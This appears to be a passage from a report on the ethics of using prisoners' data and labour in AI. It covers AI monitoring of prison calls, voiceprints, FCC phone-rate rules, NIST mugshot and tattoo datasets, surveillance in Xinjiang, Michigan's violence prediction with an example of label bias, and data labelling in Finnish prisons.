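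The company also said that prisons and jails set their own policies on recording and monitoring, and that it follows them. The public officials who sign the contracts therefore bear part of the responsibility. But a policy that requires a company to record calls for security doesn't obviously permit it to build a product from them. Whatever the law allows, a state would share ethical responsibility for the training only if it had known about it and agreed to it.

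Finally, Securus argued that the tool makes monitoring more efficient when prisons are short of staff. This is its best argument, because prisons have good reasons to look for plans to hurt someone, and other prisoners are often the victims. If a Texas model monitors only Texas prisons, the new use is also fairly close to the reason for recording the calls. The argument is weaker if Securus uses the same recordings to build something it sells elsewhere, because Texas's staffing problems can't justify that.

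### Relatives, defendants and lawyers

When a prison records a call, the words of the person outside go into the same archive as the prisoner's. A wife who answers hears the recording notice and can hang up, so in a narrow sense she has a choice that her husband lacks. But hanging up means not talking to him, and his prison chose the phone company.

What a relative says on a prison call may be combined with other records. LeoTech advertises AI agents that work across call transcripts, arrest records, social media, witness statements and police body-camera footage. An investigator who starts with a prisoner's call could use such a system to learn a good deal about a relative nobody suspects of anything.

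Securus also serves jails that hold people awaiting trial, and the market there is growing. In August 2026 the sheriff's office in Orleans Parish, which covers New Orleans, was planning to use AI to monitor calls from its jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). A defendant has more to lose from a careless remark on a jail phone than someone already serving time. He may tell his sister where he was on the night of the alleged crime, and the sheriff who holds him works with the police who arrested him. Software that monitors every call makes it much more likely that someone will notice what he said.

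Calls to lawyers need the most protection, because a defendant who can't speak frankly to his lawyer can't prepare a defence. Phone systems commonly keep a list of lawyers' numbers so that calls to them are not recorded. If a lawyer's number is missing from the list, the system treats calls to it like any others. In 2015 The Intercept reported on leaked Securus records that appeared to include at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers. Securus replied that it had found no evidence of recording such calls without the knowledge and consent of the people on them.

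That reply does not rule out the case of a lawyer who heard the usual notice and carried on because the client had no other phone. It is also unclear whether the Texas training data included any lawyers' calls. If it did, the model probably learned little that would hurt a particular defendant. Live monitoring is more dangerous because a flagged call could reveal a defence strategy to an investigator within minutes.

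TRULEO, which sells AI tools to police, advertises that its jail-call software automatically identifies lawyers' calls and excludes them from analysis. This would help if it worked reliably, but the excluded calls may still be recorded, and software that recognises a lawyer from the conversation has to process some of it first. A correct list of lawyers' phone numbers is safer because it prevents the recording.

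### Identifying a voice

Transcripts show what people say, and voiceprints are for working out who said it. A system that makes and uses them generally works like this:

1. It gets a sample of a known person's speech. A prisoner may read phrases into the phone, or the software may take the sample from his earlier calls.
2. The software turns the sample into a set of numbers that describe the sound of the voice and not the words.
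3. It stores the numbers under the person's name or account.
4. When someone makes a new call, the software measures that voice in the same way and calculates how similar the two sets of numbers are.
5. If the caller should be the account holder but the similarity is too low, the system alerts an investigator. If the investigator is looking for an unknown speaker, a high similarity produces a possible match.

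Someone has to set the threshold for how closely a caller's voice must match the prisoner's recorded voice. A strict threshold raises false alarms when a prisoner has a cold, while a loose one misses impostors.

LEO Technologies launched a product of this kind, Verus Voice AI, on July 27, 2026. Its main purpose is to catch people who make calls with someone else's PIN. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), which draws on the company's press release, quotes an executive pointing out that prisoners can share codes or be forced to give them up. A prisoner whose PIN is stolen has an interest in stopping this, because he may lose his phone credit and be blamed for what the thief said.

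LEO's software keeps building voice identities from the calls it monitors rather than relying on a single enrolment session, so a prisoner may never know when it took his voiceprint. This method could also fail in the cases the product is meant for. If a stronger prisoner has been using a weaker one's PIN for months, the software might learn the stronger man's voice from the calls on that account and treat the account's real owner as the impostor. LEO hasn't publicly explained how it prevents this.

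In the press release, LEO promised that qualified staff would review every finding before anyone acted on it. But Stan found that the company's product page, where it invited agencies to upload any voice sample and search for matches "across all conversations", promised that this would eliminate manual verification. LeoTech also advertised that the product could identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified".

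These statements are partly compatible, since an agency can search every call it holds and still have a trained person check the results. But the promise to eliminate manual verification is much harder to reconcile with mandatory review, unless LEO meant only that nobody would have to listen through the archive to find a match. A customer can't tell from the advertising whether the software requires a review or leaves that choice to the prison. This matters because a match can affect a disciplinary case, a housing decision or a referral for prosecution.

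Searching the whole archive is also riskier than checking a PIN. To check a PIN, the software compares one caller with one account holder. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. An investigator who searches 200,000 stored voices should then expect about 20 false matches. All of them will sound rather like the person he is looking for, so a reviewer will find it hard to rule them out by listening, and the real speaker may not be in the archive.

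Such a search also puts relatives and friends at risk. LEO lists identifying voices across agencies as one of the product's uses, so a woman who takes calls from a brother in one jail and a cousin in another could show up as a link between them.

Kimery (2026), in *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*, reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering a broader system that would combine voice identification with video analysis and detention records to reconstruct what detainees have been doing. ICE would build the voice profiles from its archived calls and include people outside detention who answered the phone. Those people could not have hung up to avoid being profiled, because the system did not exist when they took the call.

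ICE had only asked companies for information and had not bought anything. Manríquez reported that replies were due by October 29, 2026. ICE stated no limit on how long it would keep the profiles. That is normal enough at an early stage of buying software, but it would be a serious gap in a contract, because a voiceprint is still useful years after a detainee has won their case and gone home.

### Messages and tablets

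Prisoners increasingly write to their families on tablets that phone companies supply. Text is easier to analyse than speech because it doesn't need transcribing. In February 2026, ViaPath, a large prison phone company formerly called Global Tel Link, launched an AI product that analyses prison messages and reports on relationships and risks (ViaPath, 2026). Securus's model can also analyse texts and emails.

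These products use AI to examine messages, and ViaPath's announcement is evidence only of that use, not of training AI on messages. For Securus, the best-documented training data are recorded calls. A company that stores years of messages could quite easily train AI on them, which is a reason to ask whether it has but not evidence that it has.

The federal prison system will soon produce far more of this material. In July 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a contract to make tablets available to everyone in its custody. Prisoners will use them to send messages, make video calls, take courses, order from the prison shop, file requests, read about their health and look at religious material. Securus is supplying the tablets, along with phone and video services.

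Many prisoners will be glad to have the tablets, which make it easier to study and to see their children. Digital request forms are also harder for staff to lose. But one company's system would then hold traces of what a prisoner reads, buys, believes and worries about, as well as whom he calls. The bureau announced no plan to train AI on this data.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons plans to use AI on prisoners' communications. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* reports that LEO will transcribe, translate and help analyse them. The contract covers authorised communications, which don't necessarily include shopping orders or course records. The work, as the bureau has described it, doesn't include voiceprints, though LEO sells Verus Voice AI to existing customers.

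Translation may help some prisoners, since staff who don't speak Spanish have less reason to be suspicious of calls in Spanish if they can read a translation. It also removes whatever privacy the callers had when no one on staff could understand them.

### Who pays for the monitoring

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, limits what prisoners pay for calls. Congress strengthened the FCC's powers in January 2023 with the Martha Wright-Reed Act. The act required the FCC to make rates fair to callers and companies, and to consider the cost of any security measures "necessary" to provide the service. Since then, the dispute over rates has largely been about which measures are necessary.

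In July 2024 the FCC capped the price of phone calls from prisons and large jails at 6 cents a minute, with higher caps for smaller jails. To set each cap, it made a low and a high estimate of the cost per minute and chose a figure between them. It also banned site commissions, the payments phone companies make to prisons and sheriffs, usually out of what callers pay.

Companies had reported security costs in seven categories. The FCC's low estimate included only two of them, compliance with wiretap law and the security of the communications themselves. It left out recording, monitoring, voice biometrics and two others. The high estimate included all seven, so the 2024 rules still counted surveillance costs but gave them much less weight.

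On June 30, 2025, the FCC postponed the new caps. Bertram (2025), in *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules*, criticised this as a two-year delay to rules the commissioners had passed unanimously. On October 28, the commissioners voted two to one to replace the caps, with Anna Gomez dissenting. The FCC (2025) said the earlier approach had created unacceptable safety risks and reduced the availability of calls.

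The new method counted all seven categories in both estimates. According to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025), this added $346 million in security costs to the low estimates, out of about $570 million that the companies had reported. The commission also let companies charge up to 2 extra cents a minute to cover prisons' and jails' own costs.

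*Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* (Bertram, 2025) reports that the FCC raised the limit for a prison call from 6 cents a minute to 11, including the extra 2 cents. The most a family could pay for a 15-minute call therefore rose from 90 cents to $1.65. In jails with fewer than 50 people, the limit rose from 12 cents a minute to 19. A prison can still agree to a lower price.

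Not all of the increase is a charge for AI. Besides the 2 cents for prisons and jails, the FCC added an allowance for inflation and stopped counting free minutes when it divided the companies' costs by the number of minutes. The caps are also based on costs that companies reported in 2023, the year Securus started building its AI tools, so the caps can't reflect most of what it has spent on those tools since.

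Even so, critics are right that the decision makes it easier to charge callers for surveillance. Recording, monitoring and voice biometrics now count fully as costs of providing a phone call. The FCC acknowledged that companies' security figures could include research and the development of software platforms, some of which also support services it doesn't regulate, such as text messaging. It included these costs anyway because it could not separate them. If it does the same with newer figures when it sets permanent caps, families could pay to train models on their own conversations.

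The FCC's main defence was that the old caps threatened phone service. One company told the FCC it had stopped serving four small jails in Arizona and New Mexico, and others said that jails were giving up security tools they could no longer afford. If a jail really would cut off calls, charging a few more cents a minute is the lesser harm. But Bertram pointed out that the FCC could cite only one sheriff, in Baxter County, Arkansas, who had ended phone service because of the 2024 rules. Bertram also questioned the evidence about the New Mexico jails. According to Prison Phone Justice, Gomez complained that the companies had the relevant data and did not submit them.

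The FCC admitted that its data were poor because companies had sorted their costs inconsistently, with some putting basic functions such as blocking forbidden numbers under "monitoring". It decided to count all the costs until it had better figures. That protects the companies from undercharging, but it makes callers pay for the companies' bad records. It also gives a company little reason to report its surveillance costs separately if a clear figure might lead the FCC to exclude them.

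Companies had to comply with the new rules by April 6, 2026. Securus and a smaller company, Pay Tel, had sued over the 2024 caps because they thought the caps were too low. By February they were satisfied with the new, higher caps and wanted to drop the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* (2026). Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails* reports that a Georgia sheriff asked the FCC to let one of the largest companies charge above the cap.

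In early October 2026 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the 2024 order, including the ban on site commissions. The FCC had already replaced the 6-cent cap, so the ruling did not restore it. UCC Media Justice, a church-based group challenging the 2025 order in the same court, reported that the judges had left the question of security costs for that case. The group expects the court to hear arguments in 2027, and the higher caps apply in the meantime.

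## Mugshots, police biometrics and disciplinary files

Police and jails take mugshots of the people they book, and officers write reports about prisoners. A prisoner can't prevent either, although he can keep his voice out of the phone company's archive by giving up phone calls. Both records have ordinary purposes, since a jail has to know whom it is holding and a prison has to know who started a fight.

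A record like this typically gets into an AI system as follows:

1. An officer takes the photograph or writes the report, whether or not the person agrees.
2. The agency keeps it, often long after the case is over.
3. Years later, the agency gives a copy to a researcher or a company, usually without the name.
4. The recipient uses the copy to train a model or to test one.
5. Police or prison staff use the finished software, often on people who have been arrested or imprisoned themselves.

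After the first step, only officials are in a position to refuse.

### NIST's mugshot collections

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs large public tests of face recognition software. It has used at least three collections of mugshots for this kind of work.

| Collection | Photos | People | Origin | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
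| Special Database 18 | 3,248 | 1,573 | FBI files of dead people, passed on in the 1990s | Researchers who request it |
| Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I) | 712 | 380 | FBI files of dead people, passed on in 2008 | Researchers who request it |
| Main mugshot test set | 26,986,919 | 12,331,255 | Police bookings from 2002 to 2017 | NIST only |

In *Special Database 18*, Keegan (2023) found that 175 people in the first collection were minors when police photographed them, including two who were 12 years old. The FBI had assured NIST that everyone in the photographs had died and had a "criminal record", but NIST could not tell Keegan whether that meant a conviction or only an arrest. As far as NIST knew, nobody had told the people or their families about the database.

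After Keegan's questions, NIST paused distribution, promised to remove the minors, and said it was telling earlier recipients to delete their images. But on the database's web page, which it updated in April 2025, NIST offers the collection for "system training and testing" and still gives the total as 1,573 people. The total without the minors would be 1,398, so either NIST did not correct the description or the minors are still in the download.

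Users of the database must agree to use it only for biometric research and not to pass it on. Those terms still allow some strange research. One study that cited the database tried to infer "criminal tendency" from people's faces. The publisher later retracted it because its authors had not sought ethics committee approval, but approval would not have fixed the flaw in its premise. Sarah Lageson, a criminologist at Rutgers University, pointed out to Keegan that a mugshot shows whom a police officer decided to arrest, not necessarily who committed a crime.

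MEDS-I is smaller and better documented. *NIST Special Database 32 Multiple Encounter Dataset I (MEDS-I)* (Curry, Founds and colleagues, 2009) describes how the research contractor MITRE prepared it for the FBI, and discusses privacy but not consent. MITRE left out names and the circumstances of arrest, and painted over a name on a mechanic's shirt. It kept each person's date of birth, sex, race and weight, and noted bruises, bandages and dirt, which might affect recognition. Repeat arrests made the files more useful because they showed the same face at different ages.

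The third collection is far larger, and NIST handles it differently. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never receive. NIST does no training of its own, so these mugshots are test data, and the 12 million people in them have not contributed to the products in the way Texas prisoners contributed to the Securus model.

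The test still influences the products. In 2018 developers received technical feedback between rounds, and a high rank is good advertising. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, announced that it had ranked first in every mugshot identification test. One of them required searching a gallery of 12 million identities, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

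NIST also uses mugshots for purposes unrelated to policing. In *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*, Grother, Ngan and Hom (2025) used mugshots of 465,352 people to test how far a portrait can be compressed to fit in a QR code on an identity card and still be used to recognise the holder. NIST's research protections office decided that the study was not human subjects research.

The National Commission's objection to using prisoners because they are available seems to apply here. Anyone might carry such a card, but the people who supplied the faces had all been arrested. Each of them bore only a tiny burden, since no photograph left NIST and no one's treatment depended on the result, so the unfairness is small, though still real.

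NIST obtained formal consent from everyone in two of its other biometric datasets, Special Databases 301 and 302, according to Biometric Update's *New datasets for biometric research on multimodal and interoperable performance*. Consent would be much harder to get for the main test, because police want to know whether software can find one face among 12 million, and a test with a few hundred volunteers can't show that. The compressed portraits needed fewer people, so the case for using mugshots there rests more on convenience.

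Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised NIST in Slate in 2019. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises their complaint that the government had tested face recognition without consent on pictures of arrested people, dead people, visa applicants and abused children. They found that 47.5 percent of the photographs in the Multiple Encounter Dataset showed Black people, who made up 12.6 percent of the US population. They wanted more regulation of face recognition rather than more diverse datasets, and they did not think NIST should write the rules.

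Jennifer Huergo, a NIST spokeswoman, replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions and that NIST had used it in line with human subject protection review. She added that the images from child exploitation investigations had never left the Department of Homeland Security. Her reply reasonably answers the suspicion that NIST had broken its own rules or been careless with those images, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. An agency may have the authority to photograph people for its own mission without having their permission to use the photographs for something else.

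### Being included and being judged

The critics were objecting to two kinds of harm, which can fall on different people. Someone whose mugshot is in a dataset may lose privacy, or may have a claim not to be used this way. The finished software can also misidentify people, including those who were never in any dataset, and they may be arrested as a result. The dead people in MEDS-I can be harmed only by the use of their photos, though their families may mind.

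In December 2019, NIST published a study of how 189 face recognition algorithms performed on different groups. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one, Scientific American reported. The test data included police mugshots labeled by race. Removing Black people's mugshots would have spared those people from inclusion, but it would also have made it harder to spot software that could get other Black people wrongly arrested.

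This is the best argument for the mugshot tests. It supports measuring errors with photographs kept in a locked laboratory, but it is a much weaker argument for giving photographs of 12-year-olds to anyone who qualifies as a researcher.

Good scores on mugshots in these tests also give a detective little assurance about a blurred still from a shop camera, because mugshots are easier to match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, depending on conditions, but reports much lower accuracy on surveillance images.

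Merely including someone's tattoos in a dataset can be serious, because tattoos can identify people. In 2014 NIST and the FBI started a project called Tatt-C to improve software that recognises tattoos. The FBI mailed outside institutions CD-ROMs of about 15,000 images, mostly of prisoners' tattoos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records of the project by suing the government, and found that nearly 30 institutions had requested and received the disks. EFF's *NIST Tatt-C Dataset* (2020) reports that some tattoos showed relatives' names, faces and dates of birth, although the FBI had said the data contained nothing that could identify anyone. EFF says it identified one person within minutes by searching the web.

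According to EFF, NIST's researchers asked whether they needed an ethics review only after they had done the work. NIST's reviewer then decided that because the project was testing algorithms, its subjects were the algorithms, not the prisoners. Sophos, a security company, reported that NIST told EFF its research would improve accuracy and reduce mismatches, and that the federal rules on human subjects did not apply.

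EFF later wrote to the institutions asking them to delete the images. About a third said that they had done so, or that they had never received or used them. The University of Campinas in Brazil refused and said a professor would go on using the tattoo images until the end of the year. Many others did not answer. NIST removed identifying images from its own copy but could not remove them from copies held by others.

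For a later project, NIST kept the pictures in its own laboratory, a condition Romine (2016) set in *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-16-0018* when approving the use of tattoo images from Tennessee's prisons. The prison removed the men's identities before sending the images, which dealt with much of the privacy problem. But it also labelled the tattoos by gang, and NIST used those labels as the correct answers for the software.

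If a prison officer mistakes a common religious tattoo for a gang sign, software that makes the same mistake scores better on a test like this. EFF found that two of the nine images in NIST's earlier paper on tattoos showed Catholic imagery, including praying hands with a rosary. Years later, the software could misjudge a man with the same tattoo, even if he had never been in a Tennessee prison.

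### Tests on Uyghurs in Xinjiang

China's government has held Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in mass detention camps in the western region of Xinjiang. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detection cameras in police stations there, three metres from the person being monitored. He showed five photographs of Uyghur detainees who he said had been test subjects, according to RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, which republished the BBC report. He compared the system to a lie detector, "but far more advanced technology".

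The engineer stayed anonymous because he feared for his safety, and the BBC did not name his company. His story is plausible and detailed, but photographs of detainees can't show what software did with their faces. According to ActuIA, a French news site about AI, the Chinese embassy in London did not address the tests but said that China guaranteed the political and social rights of all ethnic groups. Beijing generally defends its surveillance in Xinjiang by saying that separatists have killed hundreds of people in attacks. That may explain why the police wanted such a system, but it doesn't justify testing it on people who couldn't leave.

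Earlier reporting makes the engineer's account more believable. Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech* (2019) cites a Financial Times report that China was introducing emotion recognition in Xinjiang, and in subway stations and airports, to identify criminal suspects. In the same report, Zhen Wenzhuang said that only a few schools and public security bureaus had products that included the technology.

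Axios also cites a July 2019 study that found no reliable way to read emotions from faces across contexts, people and cultures. An innocent person detained in a Xinjiang police station has every reason to be frightened, so even a camera that measured fear perfectly couldn't pick out the guilty. Towson University's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) quotes a critic who made a similar point, objecting that understandable nervousness became "an indication of guilt".

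Such a test also seems unlikely to work, because a researcher checking a lie detector needs to know independently who is lying. If the police supply the answers from their own suspicions, a high score means only that the software's results match those suspicions.

IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, published *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* in December 2020. It revealed a Huawei report, marked confidential, on the company's European website. The report showed that Huawei and Megvii, a large Chinese face recognition company, had tested and validated "Uyghur alarms", which could pick out Uyghur faces and alert police. Huawei deleted the report shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

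The document is stronger evidence than one witness's account, but it supports a narrower claim. A successful test does not show that police used the alarm, or that the companies had developed it with detainees' faces. Whoever trained the software must have used some collection of faces, because software can't learn to tell Uyghurs from other people without examples of both.

The alarm for Uyghurs would be unacceptable even if it made no errors, because it does more harm the more accurate it is. A fairer or larger dataset would therefore make things worse, whereas correcting a face recognition system that confuses two Black men reduces the harm it does.

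### Predicting violence in Michigan

Prison conduct records raise the opposite problem, because most of the danger comes from how predictions based on them affect the prisoner, not from keeping the records. Few people would object to a prison keeping a list of who has attacked whom, and a prison that failed to keep track would be negligent.

The Michigan Department of Corrections planned to begin testing a new prisoner classification system on December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons. Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit, helped develop it. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the system will use data as they come in, whereas the old one used information collected at scheduled reviews. Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately.

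The result matters to a prisoner because his security level affects how freely he can move, how closely officers watch him and whether he can get into vocational training or college courses. Michigan has four security levels for its general population, numbered I, II, IV and V.

The state has good reasons to want better predictions. Michigan recorded 355 assaults on staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, according to WOWO's *MDOC Unveils New Measures to Protect Staff and Inmates*. A prison also has to classify people somehow, and a tool that detects improved behaviour quickly could get a man moved to a lower security level sooner than an annual review would. Recidiviz advertises that its platform finds people eligible for reclassification or release.

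Michigan has not explained how it calculated the 30 percent. It can't mean 30 percent more correct predictions overall, because a tool that predicted no violence from anyone would already be right about 97 percent of the time. The state holds about 32,000 people, so even if a different prisoner had committed each of the 882 assaults, fewer than 3 percent would have been violent.

The figure could mean that, of every 100 men the tool rates as most dangerous, 13 commit an assault instead of 10. Or it could mean that the tool identifies 52 percent of future attackers instead of 40 percent. In the first case, 87 of those 100 men would still face tighter restrictions for violence they were not going to commit. Outsiders cannot judge whether the improvement is worthwhile without knowing which measure officials used and which data they tested the tool on.

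Michigan has also not said which records the tool uses, whether staff can overrule it or how the state will check for bias. The role of AI is unclear because Recidiviz describes its wider platform as using AI, but the state's announcement doesn't use that term for the classification tool and mentions only "evidence-based and historical data".

### When write-ups stand in for behaviour

Disciplinary write-ups would be an obvious source of historical data for a tool like Michigan's. They record only what officers saw and chose to report, so a model trained on them can be wrong even if every write-up is true.

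Suppose a prison has two blocks, East and West, each holding 1,000 men, and 200 men in each block get into a fight during the year. East has more officers, so they catch and write up half of the men who fight, while officers in West write up a quarter. A developer then trains a model to predict who will be written up.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the block | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Men who fought | 200 | 200 |
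| Men written up | 100 | 50 |
| Risk according to the model | 10% | 5% |
| Actual risk of fighting | 20% | 20% |

The model rates a man in East as twice as risky as a man in West, although they are equally likely to fight. Testing the model won't reveal the mistake if the test data are also write-ups. The next year officers again write up 100 men in East and 50 in West, so the predictions look exactly right.

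The error can also grow. Suppose the prison responds by moving the men in East to a higher security level, where officers watch them more closely and write up 150 of the 200 who fight. A new model trained on that year's records will rate them as three times as risky as the men in West, even though neither group's behaviour has changed.

A misleading gain in accuracy can arise in the same way. If the prison's old method ignored the block and gave every man the average risk of 7.5 percent, the new model is clearly better at predicting write-ups, but only because it picks up where the officers are. It is no better at predicting fights. Michigan's 30 percent may have a sounder basis, but no one can tell unless the state publishes its method.

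The two groups could also be Black and white men on the same corridor, if officers are quicker to write up one group than the other. Removing race from the data might not help, because a man's home address, his prison job or the name of the officer who wrote the report can give the model much the same information.

Arrest records are similarly ambiguous. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) reports that Black men in the main mugshot collection had an average of 2.93 photographs each and white men 2.10. A model that treated each booking as a sign of danger would rate the Black men as more dangerous, on average. The numbers alone can't show how much of the gap came from what the men did and how much from where the police were looking.

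Label bias is probably worse for minor offences than for serious violence. An officer can easily overlook an insult or a slow response to an order, but a stabbing usually puts someone in the infirmary. Michigan could therefore make its tool more reliable by training it only on serious assaults, but the tool would then have far fewer examples to learn from and might miss men whose behaviour is getting worse. Michigan could also test the tool against injuries treated in prison clinics, which depend less on which officer was watching. Some injured prisoners hide their wounds for fear of retaliation, so this check would also have errors, though different ones from those in the write-ups.

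## Data labelling by prisoners and refugees

Prisons can photograph prisoners or record their offences without their cooperation, but labelling data takes attention, and a resentful worker can choose labels at random. Anyone who wants useful labels from captive people therefore has to offer them something, usually money. The best-documented prison programmes are in Finland, where two companies needed people who could read Finnish. Refugees do similar work from camps and from their homes. They aren't guarded, but they often have no guaranteed income.

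### Vainu and the shortage of Finnish readers

Vainu, a Finnish startup, sells a database of companies that businesses use to find contractors. Its software collects facts from news articles and websites, and it needs labelled examples to learn, for instance, whether an article that mentions Apple is about the technology company or a fruit company with "apple" in its name.

Vainu labelled its English articles through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. The marketplace was of little use for Finnish, and only one trainee was labelling the Finnish texts. Chen (2019) reported in The Verge article *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* that Vainu shared a building with the headquarters of the Criminal Sanctions Agency, which ran Finland's prisons. The location gave the founders the idea of using prisoners.

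The pilot began in March 2019 with ten workstations in two closed prisons, one in Helsinki and one in Turku. *Prisoners Involved in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Rahkila, 2019), a talk by one of the agency's specialists, described two tasks. In one, a prisoner read a text and answered a simple question, such as whether it was about one company buying another. In the other, the prisoner coloured the organisations in a text green, places yellow, people's names red and job titles violet. The colouring was harder than it sounds because the right colour depended on context. Helsinki would be yellow in most sentences, but green in one about the city hiring summer workers, because there it is acting as an organisation.

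Vainu asked several prisoners the same question. If four said an article was about a takeover and one said it wasn't, the company could use the majority's answer as the label and treat the other as a mistake.

The laptops opened only Vainu's task program, stored nothing after shutdown and could reach only a few approved web addresses. Prisoners logged in with a code from the staff, so Vainu saw each completed task but not who had done it. The work therefore revealed almost nothing about the worker, whereas a prisoner whose phone calls are used to train a model gives up private conversations. The anonymity had a small drawback, since Vainu presumably couldn't recommend a good labeller to a future employer.

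Tuomas Rasila, a co-founder of Vainu, told Chen that slightly fewer than 100 prisoners were working on the project for a few hours a day. With one prisoner on each computer in the morning and another in the afternoon, ten computers are enough for only 20 people a day, so they can't all have worked every day. Perhaps they took turns over several weeks.

### Metroc's building permits

A second Finnish company, Metroc, which runs a search engine for construction projects, signed an agreement with the agency in April 2022. According to Maddie Chang, a law student who summarised a WIRED report on the project, the company wanted a language model that could read municipal documents and news articles and identify which contracts were still open to bids. Its founder, Jussi Virnala, had been a summer trainee at the justice ministry and phoned a contact to suggest the idea.

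The agency, which has since become the Prison and Probation Service of Finland, planned a one-year pilot with 12 workstations in four prisons. According to its *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, prisoners would first study the basics of the construction industry, then answer questions such as whether a document included an approved building permit or whether the project already had a contractor.

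Only about five million people speak Finnish, and wages in Finland are high. A company that needs labels for English text can send the work to Kenya, but it can't do that with Finnish. The shortage was therefore of Finnish readers who would work for very low pay. Brighter World's *Long hours and low wages* similarly argues that Metroc would probably struggle to find people outside prison for what the work paid. At an ordinary Finnish wage, it could presumably have hired students.

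Min reported for Euronews, in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*, that a session typically lasted three hours, with a break. Brighter World gives an hourly rate of €1.54, which comes to €4.62 a session. A prisoner whom Min calls Robin reported the same amount as his daily pay, up from €3 when he started. Because prisoners were paid by the day, a slow reader apparently earned as much as a fast one, but Vainu had paid the agency for each completed task.

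### What researchers and prisoners reported

Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki studied the earlier phase of prison labelling. They interviewed prison administrators, people at the AI company and the prisoners who did the work, and they watched some of the labelling. Their account is part of *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (2020), a set of conference papers by Kaun, Velkova and colleagues.

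Prison administrators thought labelling was ideal for some of the most marginal people in closed wards, such as women in men's prisons, sex offenders and young prisoners. These people may be unable to join an ordinary workshop safely, but they can label texts on their own ward or even in a solitary cell. Guards were less enthusiastic because they saw computers in a closed prison as a security risk.

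Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein expected outsiders to see the work as menial, but thought it could be more interesting than the usual alternatives, such as packaging and folding laundry. They reported pay of €4.26 a day, slightly more than for packaging. Officials said labellers in the later Metroc project were paid the same as other prison workers, though the rates may have changed in between.

The researchers wrote that prisons offered the company labour that was "cheap and untouched by competitors", but concluded that whether such work is fair depends on how the institution organises it. *Friction in data labour* (Ruckenstein, 2022) later described a tension between low-paid click work and the prison system's aim of rehabilitation.

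A year into the Metroc pilot, the university began a second study, in which researchers would observe the labelling and talk to supervisors and prisoners. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced the study in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* and reported that everyone involved was satisfied with the pilot. Eleven prisoners had taken part at Hämeenlinna, a women's prison.

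Interviews and observation are good ways to find out how prisoners experience the work, but they can't show whether it helps anyone get a job or stay out of prison. That would require comparing labellers with similar prisoners who did other work, and there are so few labellers that even a real benefit could be hard to detect.

The weakest argument for the programme is probably that it teaches job skills. Rasila promoted AI training as a field with growing demand, but he also told Chen that the tasks had "zero learning curve". Sarah Roberts, who studies information workers at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this kind of work "rote, menial, and repetitive". Metroc's course on construction may have taught people a little more. It is easier to believe the officials' more modest claim that the work improves concentration and familiarity with computers. Someone who has spent years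 in a closed prison may be afraid of using a computer, and even a dull task could help. Some prisoners at Hämeenlinna went on to take the University of Helsinki's online course on AI.

Robin, who would have preferred something physical, told Min that the work was "boring". Robin did it to pass the time and earn money, but also learned what AI was and gained some rhythm in everyday life. This is one person's view, and the prison service chose how to pass on the questions and translated the answers. Satu Rahkila, who coordinated the programme, said that most prisoners who had tried the work wanted to continue.

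Boredom isn't a serious objection to a prison job if the worker can switch to another one. Boredom was the main reason prisoners dropped out of drug studies at Eli Lilly's hospital unit in the 1970s, according to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Those men could ask to return to the prison and their friends.

### Traumatic material

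WIRED's 2023 report on Metroc quoted a Human Rights Watch researcher who worried about the precedent. The Finnish texts might be harmless, but there might be nothing to stop companies from giving prisoners traumatic material to label. Software that filters out descriptions of violence or sexual abuse has to learn from examples that somebody has read. Workers in Kenya who helped train ChatGPT had been exposed to psychologically harmful content.

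In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi replied that the prison system's rules would not allow it. He wrote that one might as well ask what stops companies from subjecting prisoners to harmful medical experiments, and answered that rules exist and that technology companies can't change a Finnish prison to suit themselves.

This comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because for decades very little stopped companies from doing that in American prisons. At Holmesburg, the officials who should have protected the prisoners cooperated with the experimenters. Lehtiniemi's reply is still persuasive about Finland, where prison staff met Metroc's developers every month and university researchers were watching, but it is much less so about a prison system that needs the money or keeps researchers out.

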